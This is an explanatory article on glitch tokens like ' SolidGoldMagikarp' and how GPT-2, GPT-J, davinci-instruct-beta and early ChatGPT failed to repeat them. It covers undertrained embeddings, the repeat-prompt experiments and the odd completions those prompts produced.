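# How GPT-2, GPT-3 and early ChatGPT responded to glitch tokens such as SolidGoldMagikarp

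## The tokens, the models and the request to repeat a string

A glitch token is a chunk of text that makes a language model behave abnormally when it appears in a prompt. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front of it. In January 2023, two researchers, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, found that OpenAI's GPT models could not repeat this string, or more than a hundred others, when asked. Instead, the models evaded the request, insulted the user, spelled out unrelated words or returned a different word.

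Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) called the strings "weird" or "anomalous" tokens in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Other people's names for them soon spread online, including "glitch", "cursed" and "unspeakable" (recorded in the pair's third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, 2023), and of these "glitch" has lasted.

### Tokens, tokenizers and embeddings

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which range from a single byte to a long word. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2 and the GPT-3 models discussed here share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, in which " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43453. The leading space is part of the token. Without it, the tokenizer splits the same letters into other tokens.

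GPT-2's tokenizer, like most of its successors, uses byte-pair encoding, which can give a username its own token. A training program starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbors that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. A string that occurs often enough in the sample gets a token whether or not it means anything, and the pieces used to build it stay in the vocabulary too. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) gives the example of " TheNitrome", which was left over from building " TheNitromeFan". "GoldMagikarp", a piece of " SolidGoldMagikarp", also has its own token, number 42202.

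The model then uses the token's number to look up a row in a table. This row, called the token's embedding, is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. It has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in a related model called GPT-J. Training adjusts the rows, and tokens with related meanings tend to end up with similar ones. When a prompt contains " SolidGoldMagikarp", the model receives only row 43453, not the letters or the words "solid" and "gold". If that row holds nothing useful, the rest of the model has no useful information about the token.

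Rumbelow and Watkins found the strings by accident while working on a project about generating prompts at SERI-MATS, a training program in AI alignment research. They were sorting embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the center of each cluster. The same few odd strings kept appearing, including " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and " SolidGoldMagikarp", instead of the typical words they expected for each cluster. Web searches explained little, so they asked ChatGPT about " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it answered as if the word were "distribute".

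### Why these strings

The accepted explanation is that the tokenizer got its vocabulary from one body of text and the model learned from a different one. In an interview for Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023), Rumbelow described the tokenizer's text as quite raw, full of odd Reddit material and the normally hidden backends of websites, and the model's training text as much more curated. Watkins discovered that several of the strings are the handles of people on a Reddit forum who count upward, one number per post. Such names appear often enough to become tokens, but the posts around them are an obvious thing to leave out of a training set. The model therefore has tokens that hardly ever appeared in its training. Their embeddings may have stayed close to their random starting values, as the pseudonymous researchers janus and jdp suggest in *Anomalous tokens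 reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023).

Later work supports this account, most strongly for models whose internals can be inspected. Land and Bartolo computed signs of undertraining from the embeddings of OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that they closely matched how often each token occurred in that data, over ten orders of magnitude. They also tested the roughly 2% of tokens that looked most undertrained in each of many models, using repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token a near-certain continuation. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. GPT-2 xl had 67 confirmed tokens out of 999 candidates. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on text less similar to the tokenizer's training text, had 200 out of 999. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same text, had 10 out of 993.

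In those results, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens of GPT-J but not of GPT-2, so the most famous glitch token is a doubtful case in the model family for which OpenAI made the vocabulary. For GPT-3, undertraining remains an inferred explanation because OpenAI has published neither the training text nor the embeddings. Undertraining also explains why a model might fail on a string, but not why it would respond with an insult in particular. Rumbelow told Vice that the idea did not fully account for "the extent of the weirdness".

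The mismatch also occurs in later models. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) gives the same cause in nearly the same terms. *From Where Words Come* (2026) finds undertrained tokens in three models for writing code. In one of them, StarCoder2, 44% of these tokens come from variable names and their parts. The paper attributes this to a few large code repositories that dominate the tokenizer's sample. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

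### The models

The models discussed here are base models and instruct models. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a text. It continues a request as a document might, so it may give an answer, but it may just as easily add another request or a line of dialogue. An instruct model is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions, so it normally answers requests.

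| Model | Kind | Details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and GPT-2 xl | base | OpenAI's smallest and largest GPT-2; xl has 1.5 billion parameters |
| GPT-J | base | an independent model with 6 billion parameters; GPT-2's vocabulary plus 143 dummy tokens |
| davinci-instruct-beta | instruct | the first GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered for following instructions |
| text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | instruct | later models, both built on the base model code-davinci-002 |
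| ChatGPT | instruct | built on code-davinci-002 as well, for conversation |

Rumbelow and Watkins tested ChatGPT, davinci-instruct-beta, GPT-J and both sizes of GPT-2. janus and jdp added text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, together with the base models behind them. Anyone can still download GPT-2 and GPT-J and repeat the experiments. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 would shut down on January 4, 2024. People know how these GPT-3 models behaved from the completions (the texts a model produces in reply to a prompt) that users saved while the models were running.

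### The test

The first conversations took place in ChatGPT, but Rumbelow and Watkins soon decided that it was the wrong tool, partly because it had no temperature control. At each step a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the temperature setting controls how freely it may pick a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same completion every time, and any difference between the completions of two prompts should come from the prompts rather than chance. ChatGPT also changed daily, with no clear account of what had changed, so a result from one week might not recur the next.

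Rumbelow and Watkins moved to davinci-instruct-beta and set the temperature to zero. They say they chose this model because they assumed it was the most capable of carrying out such a simple instruction. That assumption is questionable, since OpenAI already offered text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which were newer models for the same purpose. In the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, davinci-instruct-beta appeared only after the user clicked on "Show more models". In their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), they say that most of the bizarre behavior they found came from this one model, so the famous completions mainly show how davinci-instruct-beta behaved, rather than GPT-3 in general.

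The test itself consists of twelve repeat prompts, all minor rewordings of one request. There are six wordings, and each occurs once with single and once with double quotation marks around the string. Three of them read:

- Please can you repeat back the string '...' to me?
- Can you repeat back the string "..." to me please?
- Please repeat the string '...' back to me.

A person would read these templates as the same sentence, but a model receives a different sequence of tokens for each, and with a glitch token in the gap, a small difference could change the outcome. One prompt accidentally included an extra double quotation mark next to the string. The completion was striking, and when Rumbelow and Watkins removed the mark, they got a much duller one. (In their published list, one of the twelve templates opens with a single quotation mark and closes with a double one.) With twelve variants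 per token, they could at least see whether a response was due to the token or to one particular phrasing.

The repeat prompts worked badly on GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are base models and not trained to follow requests. They almost never repeated a glitch token when asked this way, but because of that lack of training, the failure proves little by itself. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore gave them a pattern to continue. The prompt shows three completed examples, such as 'Turntable' > 'Turntable', followed by a fourth line with the test string on the left and the right side blank. The examples include a capitalized word, a lowercase word with a leading space and a number, so that the pattern covers several types of string.

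### Why repetition is a telling test

Most questions require a language model to use several abilities at once, so a wrong answer can come from a gap in knowledge, faulty reasoning or a misread question. A request to repeat a string leaves few of these possible causes, because the model only has to copy text from the prompt and does not need to know what the string means or where it comes from.

Ordinary strings show how low the bar is. In the pattern test Rumbelow and Watkins used 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits as a baseline:

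| Model | Words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 xl | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-2 small was slightly better at repeating nonsense strings than English ones. A string can therefore be unfamiliar and still easy to repeat, because the tokenizer splits it into short tokens that were common in training, and the model copies them one by one. The same models repeated glitch tokens correctly about half the time at best. The contrast was just as clear in davinci-instruct-beta, which repeated the vast majority of tokens without trouble when Rumbelow and Watkins tested its whole vocabulary.

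To repeat a token, a model must identify it from its embedding and then assign it the highest probability in the output. Undertraining can interfere with both steps. If training has barely changed the token's embedding, the model has little information with which to identify it. Land and Bartolo point out that every training step also adjusts the output weights for all tokens, including those that do not occur in the text. If a token is never the correct output, training repeatedly lowers its score until the model routinely gives it an extremely low one.

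Comparisons with similar strings suggest that the token causes the failure, rather than how the text looks. Watkins told Vice that a GPT-3 model that answered "StreamerBot" with abuse would have repeated "streamer dot" or "streamer clot" perfectly. Vice's reporters found that ChatGPT repeated "TheNitroFan" but not "TheNitromeFan". These are informal checks on a few strings, and changing a letter changes the text as well as the tokens.

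In a cleaner version of the experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token in the input with a run of ordinary tokens that spells exactly the same text. They tested ten recent models, none of them a GPT model, and left the models themselves unchanged. On average, the models could then repeat the string, spell it and count its characters for 85% of the glitch tokens.

Asking a model to repeat a string has remained the usual way to look for glitch tokens. When people went through the vocabulary of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 two years later, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) described the simplest check as telling the model to repeat the requested string and nothing else.

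## What GPT-3 said instead of the string

Rumbelow and Watkins sorted davinci-instruct-beta's completions into ten categories and printed a few examples of each. The categories overlap. A completion about pronunciation, for instance, may also contain a glitch token other than the one in the prompt. The examples are a small selection from many thousands of completions, so they show the range of the behavior but not how often each kind occurred.

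### Evasion and security messages

In the category "evasion", GPT-3 replied that it could not hear the request ("I can't hear you."), did not understand it ("I don't know what you're talking about") or could not carry it out ("I can't say that."). Other replies repeated the word "string" from the prompt, such as "It's a string" and "You said 'string'". Rumbelow and Watkins list most of these without their prompts, but they note that "StreamerBot" often led to "I don't know what you're talking about".

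Most of these answers would make sense if there were nothing between the quotation marks. Someone who read "Please repeat the string '' back to me" might well say they didn't understand, or repeat the word "string". The answers are therefore consistent with a model that gets little usable information from the token, and need not mean that it recognized the string and withheld it.

A separate category, "security/testing", contains messages about permission, such as "You are not authorized to access this information." Others tell the user that a page is off limits or that they don't belong to some group. The category also includes "This is a test of the emergency broadcast system," the opening of an American broadcasting announcement. Rumbelow and Watkins treat all of these as a special form of evasion, as if the user lacked security clearance. But they are also stock sentences, and websites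 show the permission messages, or similar ones, to visitors who are not logged in. Nothing in the test involved permissions, so the messages are poor evidence that OpenAI had restricted these strings.

### A different word or another glitch token

In a substitution, the model repeats a different word as if it were the one requested. Rumbelow and Watkins call these "hallucinatory completions". Some tokens produced several substitutes:

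| String in the prompt | What the model returned |
|---|---|
| " DevOnline" | dog |
| " guiIcon" | idiosyncrasy |
| " strutConnector" | Comet, Canyon, Cease |
| "InstoreAndOnline" | Institute, Instruction, Instikuman |
| " Skydragon" | STRONGHOLD, Spirits, Dragons |
| " largeDownload" | Blurp, Blurf, Blunt |

GPT-3's substitutes for the same token often share a theme or a sound. Those for "InstoreAndOnline" start with the same four letters as the string, and one of those for " Skydragon" is related to it in meaning. The three for " largeDownload" resemble each other but not the string. The substitutes for some glitch tokens thus seem to partly reflect the token's spelling or meaning, while those for others are fairly consistent but unrelated to the text.

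For some long tokens, GPT-3 reproduced only the beginning of the string. Rumbelow and Watkins report completions such as "clone my clone" and "'Buyable' is a word", which match the openings of "cloneembedreportprint" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". The model evidently had some information about how these strings start, but not about the rest.

Sometimes the substitute was another glitch token, which the first post calls an "inter-referential hallucination". When asked for "EStreamFrame", the model returned "SpaceEngineers" in one completion and "?????-?????-" in another. "TPPStreamerBot" became "TPP practition", and " practition" is also on the list of glitch tokens. The Japanese string "龍喚士", which Google Translate renders as "dragon caller", led to "I am the great '" Dragonbound'!" This last completion, the best-known example in the category, came from the prompt with the accidental extra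 quotation mark, so the typing error contributed to it.

These cases complicate the claim that the tokens were "unspeakable", because davinci-instruct-beta would write "SpaceEngineers" when asked for something else. However, it could have used the ordinary tokens for "Space" and "Engineers", which would produce the same text.

### Insults, odd remarks and deities

The first post gives three examples under "insults". "StreamerBot" produced "You're a jerk." and "?????-?????-" produced "You're a fucking idiot." A token for a single unprintable byte produced "You're a nerd." All three requests used the wording "Please repeat the string ... back to me", but three examples are too few to show that this wording caused the insults.

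That wording also produced two of the examples under "bizarre/ominous humour". GPT-3 responded to "EStream" with "You're a funny little iz-a-gog." and to "MpServer" with "We are not amused." With other wordings, it responded to " externalTo" with "They're not going to be happy about this." and to " guiActiveUn" with "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often.

Many of these completions begin with "You're a" or "You are". The next words have to fit that opening, and "jerk" and "idiot" are common English continuations. If the prompt doesn't make another word more likely, the model could produce an insult even if nothing about the glitch token is hostile. The same process would then explain the banana. This is an inference from the wording, since Rumbelow and Watkins did not publish the probabilities of the words the model didn't choose.

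When prompted with " petertodd", the username of a Bitcoin developer, GPT-3 gave an ominous reply, spelling out "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" in capitals separated by hyphens. The prompt ended with "back to me immediately!", so it was not one of the twelve templates. In *' petertodd''s last stand* (Watkins, 2024), Watkins recalls that this was the first time he had been less than polite to GPT-3. He searched Google for the sentence without the hyphens and found no source, so the model probably composed it rather than repeating a quotation.

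The clearest case under "religious themes" is " Dragonbound", which produced the single word "Deity" with all twelve templates, sometimes in quotation marks. Rumbelow and Watkins saw such consistency with only one other token, "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", which the model cut short. "龍喚士" produced "Your deity is ______.", with a blank for the name. For "PsyNetMessage", the model wrote in one completion that "?????-?????-" was a word for a member of the clergy, and in another that it was a word for a member of the Church of Scientology.

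"Deity" may reflect the origin of " Dragonbound", which comes from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game whose characters include the gods Amaterasu and Tsukuyomi. A few mentions of the game in the training text could have given the token a faint association with gods. "PsyNetMessage" has no such link and appears in crash logs from Rocket League, a video game about playing soccer with cars.

### ' newcom' and the other recurring fragments

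The word fragment " newcom" appeared so often that it got its own category. Rumbelow and Watkins tested 133 glitch tokens with twelve templates each, often several times, and estimate that about 15% of the many thousands of completions contained it. The fragment, part of the word "newcomer", is an ordinary token, number 22315, which GPT models repeat without difficulty. Three other fragments, "slaught", "senal" and " volunte", also recurred, though much less often. They presumably come from "slaughter", "arsenal" and "volunteer".

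| String in the prompt | Completion |
|---|---|
| " TheNitrome" | "You can't repeat back the string ' newcom'." |
| " guiActiveUn" | "The string ' newcom' is not a word." |
| "oreAndOnline" | "You are a newcommer." |
| " Skydragon" | "slaught" |
| "GoldMagikarp" | "You said 'senal'" |
| "Downloadha" | "The string ' volunte' is not a valid string." |

The model writes a plausible reply about "the string" but puts the wrong text where the string should go. Several completions are also short scenes. When asked for "GoldMagikarp", the model wrote a dialogue in which a computer says "You said ' newcom'" and a user replies "No, I said ' newcom'". This looks more like fiction about a machine that repeats what people say than an attempt to follow the instruction.

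Nobody has explained why GPT-3 substitutes these four fragments in particular. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the fragments have "privileged positions" among GPT-3's embeddings, but say they are not sure what that would mean. They had no access to those embeddings, so they examined GPT-2 and GPT-J instead, whose completions did not show the same tendency to produce " newcom". In those models, " newcom", "senal" and "slaught" had many glitch tokens among their nearest neighbors, but so did almost every other token they checked, so this does not distinguish the fragments.

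A commenter under the follow-up post proposed that the fragments came from stemming, which cuts the endings off words to index text and could turn "newcomer" into "newcom". A reply pointed out that stemming might explain why the fragments are in the vocabulary, but not why they kept appearing in answers about glitch tokens. The 15% is only an estimate, although a fragment would have to be very common for two people to arrive at a figure like that.

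### Invented spellings and pronunciations

Some completions spelled out a word letter by letter, although the prompt had not mentioned spelling. The model answered "oreAndOnline" with "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" and " TheNitromeFan" with "R" "O" "L" "B" "E" "R" "Y". In a related category, "pronunciation", it explained how to say a word nobody had asked about. For " externalToEVA" it wrote that "senal" is pronounced "en-sir-ee-uhn". For " externalTo" it gave a pronunciation of "SpaceEngineers" and said the word means "to make a sound like a frog".

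Watkins returned to the spellings later that year in *The "spelling miracle"* (Watkins, 2023). The title is a term from Google researchers for large language models' ability to spell at all. A model receives " cheese" as token number 9891, which contains no letters, so it must somehow have learned from its training text which letters belong to that number.

Watkins first measured how well davinci-instruct-beta spells ordinary tokens. His prompt showed one example, " table" spelled as T-A-B-L-E, and then asked the model to spell another token in the same style. He used only tokens made of Roman letters, with or without a leading space, and set the temperature to zero. In a batch of 500 random tokens, the model spelled 420 correctly. Many of its mistakes were reasonable. For example, it spelled " align" as A-L-I-N-E, and for "pected" it began to spell "expected".

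He built a tool called SpellGPT for glitch tokens. It uses the model's probabilities for each possible next letter to draw the likely sequences as a branching tree, rather than recording a single answer. The standard version follows at most five possible next letters at each point, stops after twelve characters, and drops a branch when the probability of the whole sequence falls below 1%.

Watkins ran SpellGPT on 124 glitch tokens. The most likely first letter was "I" for a quarter of them. It was correct for only 20% of the 67 tokens written entirely in Roman letters. Some of those correct letters may be luck, because several glitch tokens, such as "InstoreAndOnline" and "ItemTracker", begin with "I". The other 57 tokens consisted of symbols or non-Roman characters. For 32% of these, SpellGPT's tree included A-B-C-D-E-F. N-O-T-H-I-N-G appeared in nine trees and I-D-I-O-T in eight.

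The trees also match the earlier completions in a way that rules out pure noise:

| Token | Spellings after repeat prompts | Branches in SpellGPT |
|---|---|---|
| " RandomRedditorWithNo" | SANMAKERE, SANEMA, SANKANDARA | SANMAKE, SANKEI, SAMEN |
| " strutConnector" | CATERPOOL, CATONEY, CATS | CATER, CATON, CATSON |
| " TheNitromeFan" | LOROWIN, LORIVANS, ROLBERY | ROLFS, ROLLINSON, ROBERTLO |
| " petertodd" | NUTSANDBALLS, NUTMAN | N-A-T and N-O-T |

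The model could not spell these strings, but it began with much the same wrong letters when the prompt was worded differently. A few tokens led to something meaningful. The tree for " gmaxwell", the username of the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell, had a strong branch beginning G-R-E-G. This is hard to attribute to chance and suggests that the model had learned a little about the token from its training text.

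Watkins uses the trees to explain how a spelling can turn into a proclamation. After " petertodd", the model produces letters for an unfamiliar word, and N-O-T is one likely beginning. But N-O-T also looks like the start of an English sentence. As more letters appear, the text looks less like a spelling and more like a message, and the model continues it as a message. He calls this "context feedback" and compares it to a schoolboy who is told to spell a name on the blackboard and uses the hyphens to write a rude comment instead.

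He also published much longer messages made with SpellGPT, some of them threatening or plaintive. These are weaker evidence, because he chose among the branches himself and preferred those that made sense and interested him. He describes the results as "co-authored" with the model. To show how far he had steered each one, he reported the geometric mean of its letter probabilities:

$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

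Here $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ letters in the message. A reader objected, and Watkins agreed, that a long text can score well despite a very unlikely start. If a model began to spell out the Gettysburg Address, the first letters would be improbable, but almost every later one would be easy to predict.

### Why the model fails to repeat the string

Neel Nanda, who researches how language models work internally, explained the failure in a comment under the first post. Like Land and Bartolo, he said that training teaches a model never to predict such a token. Normally, a request to repeat something could overcome this, because models develop copying circuits, parts of the network that find a token earlier in the text and make it more likely in the output. But these circuits develop through training on tokens that recur in the text. They were not trained on the glitch tokens,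 so they fail to copy them.

This explains the basic result of the repeat test well, and it fits how easily the models copied nonsense strings. But the word "never" was too strong. After more experiments with prompts, Watkins withdrew the claim that glitch tokens were unspeakable and reported that GPT-3 could output all of them. He described a mysterious "avoidance pressure" that makes the model give the obvious next token a low probability. A very low learned score would have that effect, and a helpful enough prompt could outweigh it.

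A language model has to produce some token, so if it is very unlikely to produce the correct one, it will usually produce another. Nanda's account, based on missing practice, does not explain why that other token would be the start of an insult or the word "Deity". A reader who later reviewed the first post suggests that training left the glitch tokens attached to "more or less random features", so the model reacts as though the prompt contained some arbitrary concept. A commenter under *The "spelling miracle"* adds that such a token may reliably trigger the first few tokens of a reply, after which the model mostly continues from its own words.

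Together these suggestions fit the repeated wrong openings in the spelling trees and the drift from N-O-T to a full sentence. They fit " gmaxwell" and perhaps " Dragonbound" less well, because the associations there do not look random. A proper test would require the embeddings and internal activity of davinci-instruct-beta, which researchers outside OpenAI never had access to.

### Were the tokens "triggering"?

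In the comments under the first post, Watkins wrote that he found it hard not to treat the phenomenon as a subject for psychology. The tokens seemed to be "triggering" GPT-3, and its mix of evasion and aggression reminded him of dealing with people. In *The "spelling miracle"* he quotes a theology blog that compares the completions to the defense mechanisms of traumatized patients. He likens the unprompted spellings to a prudish person spelling out an obscene word while reading aloud, though he calls some of this language anthropomorphic.

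The comparison describes the completions rather well but explains them poorly. People usually avoid a word because it means too much to them, whereas a glitch token probably means almost nothing to the model. A closer human parallel would be someone faced with an illegible word in a letter. The simpler reading is that davinci-instruct-beta was continuing a text, as language models always do, but with an input it could not interpret. The website messages, the fictional dialogues and the fill-in-the-blank sentence about a deity all look like familiar kinds of text that the model fell back on.

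An informal experiment in the comments under the follow-up post shows that a prompt can easily create the impression of a mind behind the tokens. A reader gave GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language, and asked for a sentence in which the language's inventor might describe itself. The completion began "I am a powerful being". The same prompt without any glitch tokens produced "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential", so the request alone was enough to produce the grand tone. The prompts that asked GPT-3 to repeat a string contain no such suggestion, so this cannot be the whole explanation for "Deity" or the insults.

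## How ChatGPT, GPT-2 and other GPT models differed

ChatGPT's responses to glitch tokens were much milder than davinci-instruct-beta's. One reader of the first post tried to reproduce its results in ChatGPT and got wrong words and replies that broke off early, but no insults, deities or security messages. GPT-2 and GPT-J often produced only an apology. All of these models receive " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the same single token, so the differences must come from the models and their training.

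### ChatGPT before February 14, 2023

At first, when asked to repeat glitch tokens, ChatGPT consistently replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" with "182", " guiActiveUn" with "reception" and " Smartstocks" with "Followers" over many regenerations. The answers changed as OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT. A couple of weeks later it replaced " Smartstocks" with "406", and by early February it wrote an opening quotation mark and then stopped.

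Most glitch tokens made ChatGPT stall like this. A language model ends its reply by producing a special "stop" token. After the opening quotation mark, the next token should be the requested string. If the model gives that token an extremely low probability and has no strong alternative, the stop token may be the most probable one left. This is a guess, because ChatGPT didn't show its probabilities.

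Some long glitch tokens contain shorter ones. For example, "TPPStreamerBot" contains "StreamerBot". Rumbelow and Watkins found that ChatGPT sometimes wrote the beginning of such a string and stopped where the first shorter glitch token would start. The model had evidently learned how the long token begins and could write that part with ordinary tokens, but training had taught it never to produce the obvious next token.

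An experiment in the comments under another post shows the same effect more clearly. "ertodd", the end of " petertodd", is a glitch token in its own right. A commenter put other letters in front of it, asked ChatGPT to repeat the results, and then checked how the tokenizer had split each string:

| String | Tokens | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| " tertodd" | " t", "ertodd" | t |
| " aertodd" | " a", "ertodd" | a |
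| " qwertyertodd" | " q", "wer", "ty", "ertodd" | qwerty |
| " etertodd" | " e", "ter", "t", "odd" | etertodd |
| " repeatertodd" | " repe", "ater", "t", "odd" | repeatertodd |
| " four-seatertodd" | " four", "-", "se", "ater", "t", "odd" | four-seatertodd |

All six strings end in "ertodd". ChatGPT dropped those letters when they formed a single token and repeated them when the tokenizer had split them up. This small experiment separates the effect of the token from the effect of the text, as Tang and colleagues did on a much larger scale more than three years later.

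### Did ChatGPT read the usernames as numbers?

ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" and " Smartstocks" as numbers. Both are usernames from r/counting, the Reddit forum where people count upward. A commenter suggested that the model might have learned to treat the names as numbers because, if they appeared in the training text at all, they would almost always have had numbers around them.

This requires the training text to have included at least some posts from the forum, whereas the usual explanation for glitch tokens is that such posts were left out. The two ideas are compatible if a few posts were included. But " SolidGoldMagikarp" comes from the same forum and became "distribute", and " Smartstocks" became "Followers" before it became "406". Two numbers among so many odd answers are weak evidence, and nobody checked how often ChatGPT gave numbers for glitch tokens unrelated to counting.

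### Did ChatGPT receive a blank?

Another suggestion was that glitch tokens were effectively invisible to ChatGPT. The reader who failed to get any insults asked it "What is 龍喚士?", and ChatGPT replied that the question didn't contain enough information. Asked to repeat the original question, it wrote "What is?" Its first reply, which had seemed evasive, was therefore a sensible answer to a question with a word missing. Similarly, when someone asked in Japanese who Zeus was, using the glitch token "ゼウス", ChatGPT answered that it was ChatGPT. Without the name, the Japanese question can mean "Who are you?"

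A commenter then put glitch tokens inside longer sentences to see what would happen to the gap:

| Text to repeat | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|
| A limerick's first line about "a Mechdragon from New Orleans" | replaced the token with "person" |
| A Chinese passage from *The Art of War*, with "Mechdragon" in place of "gold" | restored the Chinese word for "gold" |
| A story about a princess, containing "龍契士" and "龍喚士" | left out both tokens and closed the gaps |
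| "2+5=ertodd" | wrote "2+5=7" |

ChatGPT replaced "Mechdragon" with something that fit the context but omitted the two Japanese tokens. In another test, it removed "ertodd" and a comma that would have looked out of place. The sum is less informative than the other examples because ChatGPT also answered "7" when the commenter wrote "[blank]" instead of a glitch token, so ordinary autocompletion could produce the same result.

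When the discoverers asked ChatGPT for a poem about " petertodd", it often wrote about itself. Its poems about " Mechdragon" were about "I" or about AI in general. The discoverers at first assumed that ChatGPT was responding as if the subject were missing. But when they left the subject blank, it either asked for clarification or wrote about emptiness instead of itself, with lines such as "O! Enigmatic blank space!"

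A glitch token did not have the same effect as empty text, though it could still have been an uninformative input. Two quotation marks with nothing between them are ordinary text, and a model can recognize that something is missing. A glitch token occupies a position in the prompt and supplies an embedding, even if that embedding means little. The model may then rely on the surrounding words or on whatever the embedding resembles. The idea that the token acted as a blank fits "龍喚士" well, but it can't explain why " SolidGoldMagikarp" reliably became "distribute".

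LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023) dates the first post on glitch tokens to February 5, 2023. By February 14, OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT, but the GPT-3 models in the Playground still behaved strangely.

### GPT-2 and GPT-J

GPT-2 and GPT-J had no training in following instructions, so the pattern test, with its three examples of copied strings, is a fairer measure for them than the repeat prompts. Rumbelow and Watkins ran it on 85 glitch tokens, and both GPT-2 models and GPT-J did far worse than on the baseline strings:

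| Model | Glitch tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Surprisingly, GPT-J repeated far fewer glitch tokens than GPT-2 xl, even though it has four times as many parameters and copied every ordinary string correctly. General ability therefore doesn't determine how well a model repeats glitch tokens.

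Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the position of the embeddings might explain why some models repeat glitch tokens better than others. They measured how far each token's embedding lies from the average of all embeddings. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is only 0.06 from this center, while the mean distance is 1.00. Glitch tokens are also unusually close to the center in GPT-2 small, where " externalToEVA" is at 1.53 and the mean is 3.39. In GPT-2 xl, however, glitch tokens are among the farthest from the center, with "rawdownload" at 3.34 and a mean of 1.84. GPT-2 xl also repeats glitch tokens best of the three, so closeness to the center may make a token harder to repeat.

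Three models are too few to establish that, and they differ in other ways. GPT-J's training text resembled the text used to build the tokenizer less than GPT-2's did, which could explain why GPT-J did worse than GPT-2 xl. But OpenAI trained both sizes of GPT-2 on the same text, so training text cannot explain the gap between them. GPT-2 small is weaker in general and failed on 18 of the 100 English words, but this weakness accounts for only part of its much higher failure rate on glitch tokens.

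The models also differ in how they store embeddings. GPT-2 uses one table to read tokens and to score them as output, so training that makes a glitch token less likely in the output also moves its input embedding. GPT-J has separate tables, so the input embedding of a token that never occurs in the training data gets almost no training. This may explain why GPT-J's glitch tokens are so close together near the center, but not why the two sizes of GPT-2 show opposite arrangements.

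The two researchers found that GPT-2 and GPT-J gave blander, more predictable evasions than GPT-3 in response to the original repeat prompts. Typical replies were long apologies ("I'm really, really, really sorry, but I'm unable to do that"). Others expressed confusion about who was speaking ("I'm not sure if you're a human or a pokemon").

Occasionally, GPT-2 xl produced grandiose statements. In one completion it wrote three times in a row that it was the most powerful in the world. In another it wrote "I am not a human. I am a dragon." and then repeated the second sentence until it reached the length limit. A third began "I am the Lord your God" and went on to recite the Ten Commandments.

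These completions resemble the "Deity" answers of davinci-instruct-beta, but they're harder to interpret. GPT-2 tends to fall into loops even with ordinary prompts, and a base model may continue a request with almost any kind of text. To find out whether the glitch tokens made the dragons and gods more likely, one would have to run the same prompts many times with ordinary strings in their place.

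### Where "distribute" came from

In February 2023 janus showed that ChatGPT's response "distribute" probably came from its base model. In janus's comparison, the base model code-davinci-002 frequently wrote "distribute" and "disperse" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably wrote "distribute", and text-davinci-002 reliably wrote "disperse". All three are instruct models built on code-davinci-002. The older base model davinci did not show this behavior.

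To measure the similarity, janus gave several models a repeat prompt for " SolidGoldMagikarp" together with the start of an answer, "The word is '", and looked up the probability of each possible next token. "dis" would begin "disperse", and "dist" would begin "distribute":

| Model | Kind | "dis" | "dist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | instruct | 99.99% | 0.0000004% |
| text-davinci-003 | instruct | 0.15% | 99.84% |
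| code-davinci-002 | base | 32.04% | 32.74% |
| davinci | base | 0.04% | 0.003% |
| curie | base | 0.003% | 0.005% |
| babbage | base | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| ada | base | 0.01% | 0.06% |

code-davinci-002 gives almost two thirds of its probability to these two tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. Nothing in the prompt makes either of them a natural answer, and no other base model gives either one even 0.1%. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the two instruct models had arrived at the same pair of words independently.

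If " SolidGoldMagikarp" is also very rare in an instruct model's additional training, the model should keep roughly the embedding it inherited from its base model. janus suspected that the embedding's random starting values determine which concept it happens to resemble. If so, models that share those starting values should make the same mistake, while unrelated models should make different ones.

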